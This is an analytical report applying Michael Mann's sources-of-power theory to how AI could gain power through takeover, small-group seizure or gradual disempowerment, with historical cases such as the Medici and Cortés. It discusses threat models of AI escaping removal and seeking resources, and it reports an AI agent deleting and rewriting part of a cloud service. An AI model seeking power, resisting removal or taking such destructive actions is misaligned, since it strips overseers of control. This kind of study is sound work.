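# How advanced AI could gain social power: economic, ideological, military and political channels

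## What are the four sources of social power?

Social power is the capacity to get other people to do things they would not otherwise do. Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence describe several futures in which AI systems, or a few people who control them, hold such power over everyone else. How plausible those futures are depends partly on what the systems can do and partly on how anyone comes to hold power over a large population. Historians and sociologists have long studied the second question.

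In *The sources of social power*, the first volume of a four-volume history of power, the historical sociologist Michael Mann (1986) argues that people get others to act through four kinds of organized network, which are ideological, economic, military and political. He calls each of them a *source of social power*. Mann doesn't claim that the model provides laws, and he uses it mostly as a reminder to check all four sources before explaining a large change by any one of them. In this report, a *channel* is one of these sources considered as a route by which AI could gain influence.

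### Ideological, economic, military and political power

In the third volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann traces ideological power to a human need for ultimate meaning, shared norms and common ritual. People cannot be certain about much of what matters to them, so they fill the gaps with beliefs that nobody can test, such as those about a god or a socialist future. Those who organize such beliefs can influence the believers. Mann's main historical example is medieval Western Christendom, where kings, barons, guilds, towns and villages competed constantly. The Church gave them a thin layer of common rules, more through ritual than doctrine, and these rules kept the competition from turning into a war of all against all.

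Mann calls an ideology transcendent when it draws converts from many existing groups and builds its own network, as a new religion or a fascist movement does. An immanent ideology strengthens the morale of a group that already exists. Patriarchy was neither for most of its history. People took it for granted, and it mainly kept things as they were. Mann expects ideologists to have their best chance in a crisis, when established institutions have stopped working and no alternative has a track record.

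Economic power comes from organizing the work by which people live. Domhoff (2012), in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, quotes Mann's phrase for this work, the “extraction, transformation, distribution and consumption of the objects of nature”. It covers mining and farming, manufacturing, trade, and what people eat and use. Anyone who controls a stage of this process has power over the people who need what it produces. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, gives the example of General Motors, which ruled the assembly of cars rather than the territory around Detroit. Through car assembly, it controlled some part of the prospects of its employees, stockholders and customers, and it tried to extend this specialized control to any country where people wanted cars.

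Mann first defined military power as organized physical force “in the form of concentrated coercion”. He later decided that coercion was too weak a word, since a boss coerces a worker by threatening dismissal and a bishop can cow a priest into silence. He now defines military power as “the social organization of concentrated lethal violence”, a definition that covers terrorists, paramilitaries and criminal gangs as well as armies. Soldiers can control everyday behaviour only near their own supply and communication lines, in places with enough surplus to support them. Over a far larger area they can punish people, and the threat of punishment is enough to extract tribute and outward submission. Mann's modern example is Britain's 1982 expedition to the Falkland Islands, which could defeat and discredit the Argentine regime, and could have done so again, but could not give the islands a political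 future.

Political power is the centralized regulation of social life across a territory. Officials exercise it through law and deliberation in courts, councils, assemblies and ministries. Mann reserves the term for states, whereas the sociologist Max Weber applied it to organizations of every kind. A present-day state can, for example, assess and tax its residents' income and wealth at source without asking them, their neighbours or their kin, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850.

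Most social theorists treat military power as part of political power, and several have criticized Mann for separating them. His reasons are mainly historical. Feudal levies, knightly orders, guerrilla bands and the British East India Company's private army all fought largely outside state control. Even where the state owns the army, soldiers and civil servants usually work in separate hierarchies, and military coups show how separate these can be. Armies can also conquer new territory, while governments can only regulate territory they already hold. When protest turns violent, police typically start with non-lethal tactics, then mixed units make shows of force, and only after that do soldiers kill. Mann interprets this escalation as a shift from political to military power. The Nazi and Stalinist regimes skipped the intermediate steps, and Mann concedes that political and military power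 fused there. He replies that economic and political power also fused in the Soviet Union, and that this is no reason to stop distinguishing between an economy and a state.

The sources also differ in when and how quickly they take effect. Economic power acts gradually and persistently because it is so deeply embedded in everyday life. Ideological power is erratic and can have little effect for centuries before it suddenly matters a great deal. Military power is used rarely and violently, though its techniques accumulate between wars. Political power works through routine. Anyone who watches for only one of these patterns is likely to miss shifts of power that follow the others.

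### Overlapping networks, and the organizations that carry power

Mann argues that what people call “French society” or “American society” is many overlapping and intersecting networks of interaction, whose boundaries almost never coincide, rather than a single bounded whole. Healy (2012), in *The Sources of Social Power*, picks out the passage where Mann writes “Societies are not unitary” as the core of the approach.

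A Catholic man working on a General Motors assembly line in Detroit in 1950 belonged to a church led from Rome and worked for a company that sold cars on several continents. The laws he lived under stopped at the Canadian border, just across the river, while the army that could draft him had troops in Germany and Korea. None of these four organizations contained the other three, and they were not all parts of one larger system.

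The networks borrow from one another and sometimes merge. P2P Foundation's *Four Power Networks Theory of Michael Mann* cites Mann's contrast between medieval European states, which were almost purely political, and states in modern capitalist societies, which are also economic organizations. The networks can also collide, and the result can transform everyone's position without anyone having planned it. Tooze's *Empires at War* calls Mann's account of July 1914 the best demonstration of the whole theory. In that account, parliaments, general staffs, mass publics and economic interests each acted in ways that made sense separately but together produced a catastrophe.

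A further claim is that power always depends on organization. Schroeder, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book of essays on Mann, writes that an ideology that no network or organization carries “can't do anything”. Schroeder's example is the French Revolution, whose ideas reached many readers abroad but had limited practical effect because the networks available to carry them were limited. France's military defeat in 1815 restricted them further. Domhoff defines an organization as a set of rules and roles by which people routinely do something together. Knowledge, weapons and money therefore give power only to someone who can connect them to routines like those of a payroll, a congregation, a chain of command or a registry, and the same is true of intelligence, whether human or artificial.

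### Three ways to describe power

Mann describes the power of any organization with three pairs of terms. The first pair concerns reach and depth. *Extensive* power organizes large numbers of people over wide territories and requires only “minimally stable cooperation” from them, according to his 1986 definition, which *Interrogations Week 8* (Slez, Chakraborty and colleagues) reproduces. *Intensive* power organizes people tightly and gets a high level of commitment from them, whatever their number.

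The second pair concerns how people come to comply. *Authoritative* power works through commands that people consciously obey. *Diffused* power spreads without commands, through many decentralized interactions, and the people it constrains may experience it as natural or not notice it. Market prices are the standard example. They can keep a baker from selling bread below the cost of flour, even though nobody has ordered the baker not to.

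The University of Sussex lecture notes *6 Sources of power* describe military and political power as authoritative, ideological power as generally diffused with some authoritative parts, and economic power as a mix of markets and corporate hierarchies.

| Organization | Extensive or intensive? | Authoritative or diffused? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Army | Intensive among its own soldiers; extensive but shallow over civilians within striking range | Authoritative: officers give orders and soldiers obey |
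| Market | Extensive: strangers in many countries cooperate a little, one exchange at a time | Diffused: prices constrain buyers and sellers without a command |
| Church | Both: it crosses borders and asks deep commitment of believers | Mostly diffused, as belief passes between people; authoritative where clergy give rulings |
| Tax office | Extensive: it reaches households across a territory but wants only money and paperwork | Authoritative: officials issue demands that bind in law |

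The table's entries are rough. A village market where everyone knows everyone is hardly extensive, and some churches have no clergy who could give a ruling. But the table shows that organizations of equal size can differ greatly in how much they can demand of people. A regiment of a few hundred can ask its soldiers to die for it, which a tax office could not ask of the tens of millions of people it has on file. Mann thinks the most effective power combines the different forms, so he doubts that any single source, such as the economy or the military, could determine the shape of a society alone.

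The third pair distinguishes *distributive* power, which some people hold over others, from *collective* power, which people gain jointly, over nature or over third parties, by cooperating. Collective power can grow greatly. By Mann's figures, the world's population grew about fourfold between 1900 and 2010, to nearly 7 billion, and the average lifespan doubled. Most relationships contain both kinds of power. Workers and employers, for example, fight over wages but also need each other to produce anything. So a change can increase what a population achieves together while leaving most of its members with less say, and figures for output or prosperity will not show that loss.

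### Why the many comply, and where new powers come from

Domhoff thinks collective power came first in human history and large hierarchies came much later. He relies on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who compared hundreds of ethnographies of small-scale societies. In hunting and gathering bands, and in many tribes, members used gossip, scolding, shunning and, as a last resort, killing to stop anyone who tried to dominate them. The men in these groups still dominated the women, often with the help of the same organizations. Once permanent hierarchies appeared, ordinary members could no longer replace their leaders.

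Mann uses the term *organizational outflanking* to explain why they have so rarely recovered it. People who hate their rulers and outnumber them may still be unable to resist, because they lack an organization as wide as the rulers' own. Peasants can talk to others in their own valley, but the landlords and officials above them can talk to their counterparts in every valley and bring in outside force against the one that rebels. Peasants elsewhere may have the same grievance, but without a way to coordinate, each village faces the rulers' whole organization alone.

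Domhoff's history of class conflict fits the idea of outflanking well, though he does not use the term. Class conflict requires that both sides have the means to organize over an extended area. Where only the owners have them, the result is exploitation with occasional uprisings. He thinks dominant classes have been well organized for much of Western history, while class conflict has been important only in certain periods, such as ancient Greece, early Rome and the capitalist era. Outflanking is also a reason not to read obedience as approval, since a population can comply for generations without having been persuaded.

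Mann explains social change by *interstitial emergence*, the growth of new power networks in the gaps between established institutions. No ruling organization covers everything people do, and the four kinds of network have different boundaries, so some activities always escape close supervision because they seem harmless or fall between two jurisdictions. People who meet through these activities form ties and routines, some of which grow until the old institutions have to bargain with them, absorb them or fight them. Martin Luther's theology, for example, began mainly as an answer to disputes inside the Catholic Church and changed world history only after it became connected with capitalism and with shifts in power between states.

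In 1986 Mann described change as coming in bursts from the gaps between institutions, but he has since qualified this. In his 2012 preface he gives more weight to established institutions that are themselves changing slowly, above all capitalism. He argues that the great turning points came when a new network met an older, slowly developing institution. He thinks some of these meetings were accidental and others resulted from the actions of a great many people over a long time.

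### Despotic and infrastructural power

Mann distinguishes two senses in which a state can be powerful. *Despotic power* is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. *Infrastructural power* is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. The Chinese emperor had great despotic power because, as Son of Heaven, he owned all of China in principle and could do as he liked with anyone in it. But his infrastructural power was weak, so he had difficulty getting at subjects who were out of his sight.

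The two vary independently, and in 1984 Mann combined them into four ideal types, simplified models that real states approach more or less closely.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Rome | Authoritarian: the Soviet Union |

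A feudal king governed mostly through magnates, clerics and towns, who had their own infrastructure and lent it to him by contract. Roman emperors had their own agents but had limited reach into society without help from other powerful groups. Mann hesitantly chose the label “bureaucratic” for a state that can organize a great deal but cannot set its own goals. In a democracy, groups outside the state largely decide what it will do, and its officials can then enforce the decision almost anywhere within a day. In an authoritarian state, all significant power has to pass through the state's own chain of command, so rival groups must compete for control of the state.

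Over the long run, infrastructural power has grown, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall trend. The growth comes from writing, coinage and standard weights, faster transport and messages, and a division of labour among officials. None of these techniques inherently belongs to the state. Writing began in Mesopotamia among scribes who kept accounts for temple storehouses, and it helped the first empires run their justice and communications. By about 1000 BC, simpler alphabets were in use, and traders, village priests and loose federations such as those of the Phoenicians and Greeks had become the pioneers of writing, which went on to undermine the despotism it had supported. Techniques can also pass from private groups to the state. Mann points to the Soviet Union, whose planners ran communications, surveillance and accounting systems much like those that Western capitalist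 firms had pioneered. We therefore cannot tell from a new administrative technique alone whether rulers or their subjects will gain from it.

Democracies combine high infrastructural power with low despotic power, but Mann argues that the first can still increase the second. The more binding rules a state can enforce, the more likely it is to acquire despotic power over individuals and small, marginal groups, even while it remains weak against the dominant ones. He also expects a limit, because despotism can reduce infrastructural power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some of theirs this way, and neither mobilized its population in the Second World War as fully as Britain did, where rulers had far less freedom to act alone but more people took part.

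### Rulers have needed other people

Rulers in all four types of state have depended on the cooperation of many people. An emperor's edict took effect in a province only if governors, tax collectors and local notables acted on it. Elected politicians today have far better machinery for carrying out their decisions, but Mann judges their power to change the fundamental rules feeble unless a formidable social movement backs them. Mann follows the sociologist Talcott Parsons in holding that force alone soon loses its effect. Using force also requires cooperation, because soldiers have to keep obeying.

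Gene Sharp, a political scientist known for his work on nonviolent resistance, built a theory of resistance on this dependence. He proposed cutting off the sources of a ruler's power, which in practice means that the clerks, police, workers and taxpayers who supply it stop doing so. Sharp observes in *Social Power and Political Freedom* that people commonly assume only something like a violent revolution or an international war can weaken a ruler who refuses to accept limits. A coup or an election usually leaves state institutions intact for the next ruler.

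Rulers depend on other people's cooperation, but this protects people less than it may seem to. Outflanked people cooperate because they see no alternative, and rulers can easily punish a refusal that nobody coordinates. Rulers can also choose whose cooperation to rely on. Mann describes how Louis Bonaparte, in nineteenth-century France, played industrialists, financiers, shopkeepers, peasants and workers against each other, and how the Prussian state used a declining class of landlords to hold on to autocratic power. All these groups needed the state, but none could capture it. Still, rulers have not been able to do without everybody at once. They have always needed people to do the accounts, carry messages and bear arms, and those people could in principle have refused.

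### Three scenarios for AI

Advanced AI could affect this dependence because it might do the work rulers have needed people for, or might come to direct that work itself. The most relevant systems are *AI agents*, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software, accounts or machines. For example, a system that finds a supplier, negotiates the price, pays the invoice and follows up on the delivery is an agent, unlike a program that drafts a letter on request.

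In an *AI takeover*, AI systems deliberately seize power from humans. The word “deliberately” excludes accidents, as well as influence that people hand over and can take back.

In a *small-group seizure*, a few people use AI they control to take power from everyone else. The AI may do exactly what its owners ask. The danger is that these people would need to persuade, pay or frighten very few others.

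In *gradual disempowerment*, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. This requires no seizure of power, and each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it.

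## When does an AI hold power rather than serve someone who does?

In a small-group seizure, the AI's owners end up with the power, while in an AI takeover the systems themselves do. The two differ in whether anyone can still stop the AI, but an observer could easily confuse them because the same software might be running the same factories and accounts in both.

An AI can be in one of three positions. It is a *tool* when a person makes each decision and uses the AI to prepare or carry out those decisions. It is a *delegate*, and exercises *delegated power*, when it makes decisions itself on behalf of people who can still withdraw its authority. It has *independent power* when no person or institution can withdraw that power in practice.

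*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a related test. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorization that says what it may do for them, and autonomous if nobody does. Ferreira distinguishes this mandate from ownership. An owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, whether or not it acts for anyone. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous in this sense, yet its owner can turn it off. So an AI holds independent power only if nobody holds a mandate over it and attempts to shut it down fail.

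### A purchasing system in all three positions

A pump manufacturer might buy aluminium castings, motors and office software from a few hundred suppliers. At first it uses AI as a tool. The program collects and ranks quotations, and an employee picks one and signs the order. If the program fails, the employee phones suppliers instead, which takes an afternoon.

The program becomes a delegate only if the company gives it a budget, rules and access to an account, and people stop approving every order. Companies can already do this. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that customers of Amazon's online store for business software can give AI agents a budget and rules for choosing what to buy. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that negotiate and close deals with suppliers, while the companies using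 them are still working out how much authority software should have.

An AI can shift gradually from serving people who hold power to holding some itself. Vladimir Keil, who runs the purchasing start-up Lio, described such a shift in an October 2026 podcast that 鲍 summarizes in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. Because no customer trusts an autonomous negotiator on the first day, Lio's agent begins with negotiations over perhaps $10,000 or $20,000, and a person approves the move it proposes in each round. As trust grows, customers let the agent negotiate alone, first over a few thousand dollars and later over tens or even hundreds of thousands. Engineers stay involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. Keil is selling the product, but the sequence is plausible. Under this arrangement, a company can use the same system as a tool for its largest contracts and as a delegate for small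 ones.

A delegate can lose its authority if the company revokes its mandate, the vendor shuts the system down, or a bank freezes the account. Online platforms may also refuse to deal with agents. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that an agent's authority derives from the account holder it acts for, and that the law has not settled whether account holders may choose to act through an agent.

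For the purchasing system to gain independent power, all of these would have to stop working, even if the rights still existed on paper. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) uses Max Weber's distinction between the formal right to issue a command and the probability that people will obey it. The pump company's directors might keep the right to dismiss the system long after they had lost the ability to do so. Keil says about 80% of purchasing work happens outside a company's record systems, and an $8,000 order of aluminium may involve 500 emails and 30 meetings. Once agents handle that correspondence and the buyers have left, perhaps nobody in the company knows which foundry can deliver at short notice. Switching the system off could then stop the factory within a week.

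Even that is dependence, which the company could end by hiring buyers and putting up with some bad months, or by moving to another vendor. Nothing Keil describes is close to independent power, which would require the system to keep paying for its own computers from accounts that no company, bank or court could close, and suppliers to keep filling its orders.

A nearer possibility is that power moves to other people. *The Authority Resolution Framework* argues that an agent has no interest of its own in being obeyed, so introducing agents shifts power to whoever designs and configures them. If thousands of customers use the same system, an engineer at the vendor who sets how it ranks suppliers by default could affect which foundries stay in business. A small group could use delegation in this way to seize power. Agents may not always lack such an interest, though. Money and other resources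 help with almost any goal, so a system might seek them whatever its goals are.

### AI could gain power without people losing it

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales reviews that last argument and is sceptical of parts of it. But he assumes for the sake of discussion that AI systems acquire a great deal of power, and asks whether humans would lose any.

Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment. *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach's power over a team is legitimate, and so doesn't disempower the players, if they consent to it and the coach works for their benefit. *Incapacitation* means that AI undermines people's capacity to build a good life, for instance by depriving them of food, shelter or social ties. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that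 shape civilization.

Bales thinks that people who argue humans must lose power if AI gains it are confusing two meanings of the word. *Power-over* is close to Mann's distributive power, which some people hold over others, so no one can have it unless someone else is dominated. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while the patients become healthier. The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power concerns power-to, so the conclusion that humans lose out needs further premises.

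For domination, those premises concern what AI could gain from controlling people. A weak system could not control them, and a very strong one might have no use for their labour and little to fear from them. Only systems in between, in what Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, would have both the means and the motive. Even they might prefer trade, since people who are attacked fight back and may have AI of their own. The purchasing agent, for example, gets its castings by paying the foundry, which may welcome the order.

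Incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend more on the scope of a system's goals. An agent that has to keep one factory supplied this quarter needs few resources and has no reason to influence who governs the country. If its goal were to accumulate as much aluminium as possible, forever, it might take resources that people need to live, or try to steer the whole economy towards mining. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have such unbounded goals. One form can also occur without the other. If AI systems ran the rest of the Milky Way and left Earth to humans, people could live well while having no say in most of what civilization did.

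This reassurance is incomplete, partly because Bales concentrates on domination that someone actually exercises. On another view, which he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, the mere ability to control others counts as domination, and Bales accepts that very powerful AI systems would probably dominate humans in that sense. A company would be dominated in the same sense, on a smaller scale, if it had a perfectly obliging AI agent that it could not remove. Bales also sets aside the case in which many systems with modest goals do the damage together. That case matters a good deal for gradual disempowerment, which does not require any single system to have large ambitions. He concludes that radical disempowerment becomes likely if one grants some very strong assumptions, but that the arguments for those assumptions remain speculative.

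### Is AI a fourth kind of actor?

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems are no longer just tools. It treats them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It does not claim that these systems are conscious. Courts and governments came to treat corporations as actors because it was practical, and the paper argues that the same reasoning applies to these AI systems.

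By their test, an entity is an actor when others have to adjust their behaviour to what it does, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. A fraud-detection system that leads a bank to freeze a customer's account qualifies. Markets constrain nearly everyone but are not actors in this sense, because nobody can trace a particular decision back to “the market”. An AI system, by contrast, has identifiable boundaries and produces separate outputs that someone can contest.

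By this test, the purchasing agent is an actor in relation to some people but not others. A foundry that sells most of its castings to the pump company has to fit its bids to the agent and accept its refusals, and may have no human buyer to call, so the agent is an actor in relation to the foundry. It isn't one in relation to the company's finance director, who can change the agent's budget at any time. The test therefore identifies power over particular people. A delegate, whether an AI or a human purchasing manager, can pass it as easily as an independent holder of power.

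The cases that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe also look like delegation. In 2020 the British government cancelled exams and used an algorithm to assign grades instead. The algorithm systematically marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and the government dropped it after a public outcry. The researchers conclude that AI's legitimacy is “entirely derivative”, borrowed from the humans and institutions that rely on it, because a system cannot rebuild trust by itself after a failure. Governments do not always drop a faulty system entirely, however. A British welfare department paused only parts of one that had wrongly flagged around 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud, and its underlying logic stayed in place.

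They also list five forms of power that any of the four actors might use, and cite Mann as one of their sources. Their list partly overlaps with Mann's.

| Form of power in *The Digital Gorilla* | What it covers | Nearest source in Mann | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economic | Allocating or withholding resources, capital and labour | Economic | Small |
| Epistemic | Controlling data and information systems | Partly ideological | Mann has no separate source for information; organizations of all four kinds keep records |
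| Narrative | Shaping opinion and behaviour through communication | Ideological | Mann puts more weight on meaning, shared norms and ritual |
| Authoritative | Commands that people accept as legitimate | Political | Includes companies and cultural institutions, while Mann's political power belongs to states |
| Physical | Force, and control over movement and space | Military | Includes police and infrastructure, while Mann requires concentrated lethal violence |

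Mann uses "authoritative" for any power that works through commands, including an army's, whereas *The Digital Gorilla* uses it for power that rests on consent. More fundamentally, Mann's sources of power are networks of organized people, while the paper's five forms are more like levers. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list autonomous procurement among AI's economic levers. Mann's approach would lead us to ask who makes the payment, drives the truck and enforces the contract after the agent has placed its order, so it better reveals what the agent lacks. The paper's separate heading for epistemic power is still useful, because a system that controls what managers know about prices can influence them a great deal without offering them any ideology.

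### Or a social technology, like a market?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models, which learn from huge collections of text, images and video, are a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, rather than agents. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare this to a market price, which condenses many facts about production into one number that a buyer can act on. People have long talked about markets and states as if they were persons. On this view, asking whether an AI holds power is a bit like asking whether a price does, and it would be more useful to ask who gains and who loses from this new way of using information.

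A 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute develops the idea with a case from nineteenth-century Chicago. Grain dealers introduced standard grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. This helped trade, but grain elevator owners could mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade, at the farmers' expense. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to organize against a system that looked purely technical. The essay also argues that no calculation can settle a trade-off between goals that have no common measure. In purchasing, someone must decide how much reliability is worth in dollars, and an AI system can make that decision hard to find.

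This works well for the pump company as long as its agent is a delegate. According to Keil, large companies used to leave purchases below $50,000 unnegotiated because they had no staff to do it. An agent that negotiates these purchases moves money from small suppliers to the company, and some of it to the vendor. Calling the agent a new kind of actor adds little to that account.

The view is harder to apply to systems that act for long periods on their own. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that artificial systems might one day revise their own picture of the world and design new goals, but that existing ones were very far from doing so. They compared language models to library card catalogues. Ferreira describes current agents that revise their plans, check their progress and keep working until they judge a task complete. People still set most of the tasks, but these agents can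 do things a card catalogue cannot, such as negotiate a contract.

Neither side settles whether people could remove the AI. Something without intentions can still be impossible to switch off, as markets are. Suppose pump makers and foundries all left their buying and selling to AI agents. Any company could replace its own agent, so no agent would pass the test for an actor within its own company. Yet a company that went back to human buyers might be too slow to compete. In that case, people would have lost power to the arrangement as a whole, without any single AI having gained it. Mann's term *diffused power* fits this case, which resembles gradual disempowerment much more than a takeover.

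### What having control consists in

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, or an honest lottery, which nobody can reliably win. The paper calls whoever sets a goal an *entity* and whatever the entity uses to achieve it a *system*. The pump company is an entity and its purchasing agent is part of its system, though a sufficiently autonomous agent may count as an entity too.

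Control in this sense has four requirements. The entity must be able to set and change goals. Its system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, as well as *requisite variety*, a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances the environment produces. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. So the pump company loses some control if it cannot make the agent drop a supplier, if the agent works from outdated stock figures, if a port strike causes more delays than the agent can handle, or if the agent saves money by buying castings that crack.

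The last two requirements conflict. Strict rules keep an agent in line with the company's wishes but leave it fewer ways to respond to the strike. Chin and colleagues therefore don't expect control at every level. A delivery company does not decide how each driver takes each bend, but it remains in control as long as the parcels arrive. Chin and colleagues express this as a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that returns "yes" when system *s* can reliably achieve goal *g*. An entity is in control of a goal if it has some system for which the function returns "yes", and it may be in control of one goal but not another. For example, the pump company could control its supply of castings but not which foundries it supports.

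Humans can therefore lose control without AI gaining any. Two Amazon booksellers once used automatic pricing systems that reacted to each other until a book was priced at more than $23 million, which made a sale impossible. According to Chin and colleagues, an AI agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Neither episode gave an AI more power. Such failures could also spread, because three developers supplied 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025.

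People can also regain control. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again, which it could do because there were still people to hire.

The definition mostly measures success, so it can miss a loss of control. If a company cannot remove an agent that always delivers the castings, the company will still seem to be in control until it wants something else. The requirement that an entity can change its goals covers this case, but the company may only discover the problem when it tries to change them.

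### What to ask about each channel

We can ask how AI enters an institution and what it still needs from humans in armies, churches and ministries as well as in the purchasing department. There, the agent was given a budget and an account after a trial on small orders. It still depends on a bank to honour its payments, on foundries to cast the metal and on someone to keep its computers running. Anything that AI needs to gain or keep power in a channel, but does not control, is a *bottleneck*.

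It also matters who can remove the AI, how quickly, and what they would lose by doing so. The right to dismiss an AI is much more useful if removing it takes an afternoon than if it stops the factory for a month. Removal can become that disruptive without anyone deciding that it should, as the people who used to do the work retire or find other jobs.

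## How have new groups gained power in the past?

No AI has yet gained independent power, so the evidence on how outsiders come to rule comes from human history. Four cases cover a wide range of starting points: the early Christians in the Roman Empire, the Medici family in Florence, Hernán Cortés in Mexico and the English East India Company in Bengal.

| Newcomer | Held at the start | Local allies | First channel | Time to power |
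| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early Christians | A few followers, no office and little money | Converts in every class, and eventually emperors | Ideological | About 300 years |
| The Medici | A growing bank, but a 20-year ban from public office, imposed in 1400 | Noble families whom the rulers shunned, and newly risen neighbours | Economic | 34 years |
| Cortés | About 500 soldiers, with some horses and cannon | Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs | Military | Two years |
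| East India Company | Trading posts, a royal charter and a small army | A Bengali general and local bankers | Economic | A century of trade, then eight years |

### Christianity used the Empire's roads, then its law

*Ideology transcendent* (Mann, 2012) describes two kinds of ideology that competed in the later Roman Empire. One was the ruling class's shared education and way of life, which kept up that class's morale. The other was Christianity, which spread across an enormous area and drew people from all the major classes.

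The Roman Empire unintentionally helped Christianity spread. Christians travelled on Roman roads and shipping routes, and wrote to each other in Greek, the common language of the eastern towns. Kulikowski, in *Christianity*, argues that the religion could not have developed as it did if Rome had not already opened such a large area to communication. *Spatial constraints on the diffusion of religious innovations* (Fousek, Kaše and colleagues, 2018) models its spread as diffusion through the Roman transport network, using estimates of each city's population.

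Christians also built their own organization in the gaps between official institutions, with bishops and congregations that stayed in touch by letter. Constantine began to favour the Church after 312 and declared the rulings of the Council of Nicaea in 325 binding on all Christians. Kulikowski thinks this decision, and later emperors' efforts to enforce orthodoxy, made the Church's regional groupings and communication networks much stronger. Christians therefore gained political power last, when a ruler adopted an organization that had been growing for almost three centuries.

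### The Medici connected people who avoided each other

Although the Medici were not poor, the families who regained control of Florence after a revolt of wool workers in 1378 treated them as class traitors, because a Medici relative had led the campaign that set off the revolt. These families, whom historians call the oligarchs, refused to marry into disloyal families and instead married each other across the whole city.

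Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, reconstructed marriages, business partnerships, loans and other ties among 92 elite families. They found that the Medici kept two sets of supporters apart. The Medici married into old noble families from other parts of Florence, many of whom the oligarchs had shunned. They did business with "new men", who lived nearby and whose families had only recently gained the right to hold office. Within their home quarter, the Medici made 14% of their marriages, compared with 36% for the leading oligarch families. They had 59% of their economic ties there, compared with 31% for the oligarchs.

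The Medici's two sets of supporters despised each other and seldom met, so they could coordinate only through the Medici and could not easily combine against them. Among the families that depended on the Medici for access to the rest of the elite, 93% joined the Medici party. The oligarchs had many more ties with one another, but many of them were equals, each with a claim to lead.

War taxes in Florence between 1424 and 1433 threatened to ruin rich families of every kind. New men looked for patrons who could get their assessments reduced. The oligarchs' ties to each other discouraged them from helping, but the Medici helped some. Cosimo de' Medici, who headed the family by the end of the 1420s, also lent heavily to the government, which made him look like the city's financial saviour.

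In September 1434, while Cosimo was in exile in Venice, Rinaldo Albizzi, the oligarchs' nominal leader, told his supporters to bring troops to a square so that they could seize the city hall. Some came, saw how few others were there, and left. The Medici's supporters assembled at once, although Cosimo was not there to lead them. Albizzi's side gave up without a battle, and the government called Cosimo home.

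Money alone cannot explain the Medici's rise, because the Alberti had also been the pope's main bankers and the oligarchs banished them anyway. Padgett and Ansell put more weight on the Medici's position between groups and on *robust action*, which means keeping one's options open by acting in ways that different people can interpret differently. Cosimo responded to requests and seldom gave a speech or stated a goal. New men could therefore think of him as their champion, while his noble in-laws could assume he was only using the new men.

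They also argue that Cosimo had no plan to take over the state until very late. The first evidence that the Medici coordinated to manipulate elections dates from 1427. This is hard to confirm, since Cosimo hid his intentions even from his own servants and would not have left much evidence of a plan. But the party's structure came largely from the oligarchs' decisions about whom to exclude, which Cosimo could not have arranged.

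### Cortés and the Company took over working empires

Cortés landed in 1519 and needed interpreters to speak to anyone he met. The Aztecs ruled through tributary states that kept their own leaders, and some of their neighbours, above all Tlaxcala, had never submitted. Cortés entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage, but in 1520 the inhabitants drove his forces out, inflicting heavy losses. Tlaxcala sheltered him. When he besieged the capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and the city fell that August.

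The Spanish then governed through local nobles and collected tribute and forced labour under the existing systems. They later broke their treaties with their allies, though Tlaxcala kept some privileges.

The East India Company had traded in Bengal for about a century when the province's ruler, the nawab, captured its settlement at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive retook it with troops from Madras, then conspired with Mir Jafar, who commanded part of the nawab's army, and with bankers who wanted a different ruler. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, and the nawab had perhaps 50,000, but a large part of the nawab's army stood aside. Mir Jafar became nawab, and the Company received around £2.5 million.

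In 1765, after another war, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company lacked the staff to assess millions of peasants, so at first it left the work to the Indian officials who already did it. The Company had used money from trade to pay for soldiers, and a victory that depended on bribery and defection had led to its control of a state's revenue.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors

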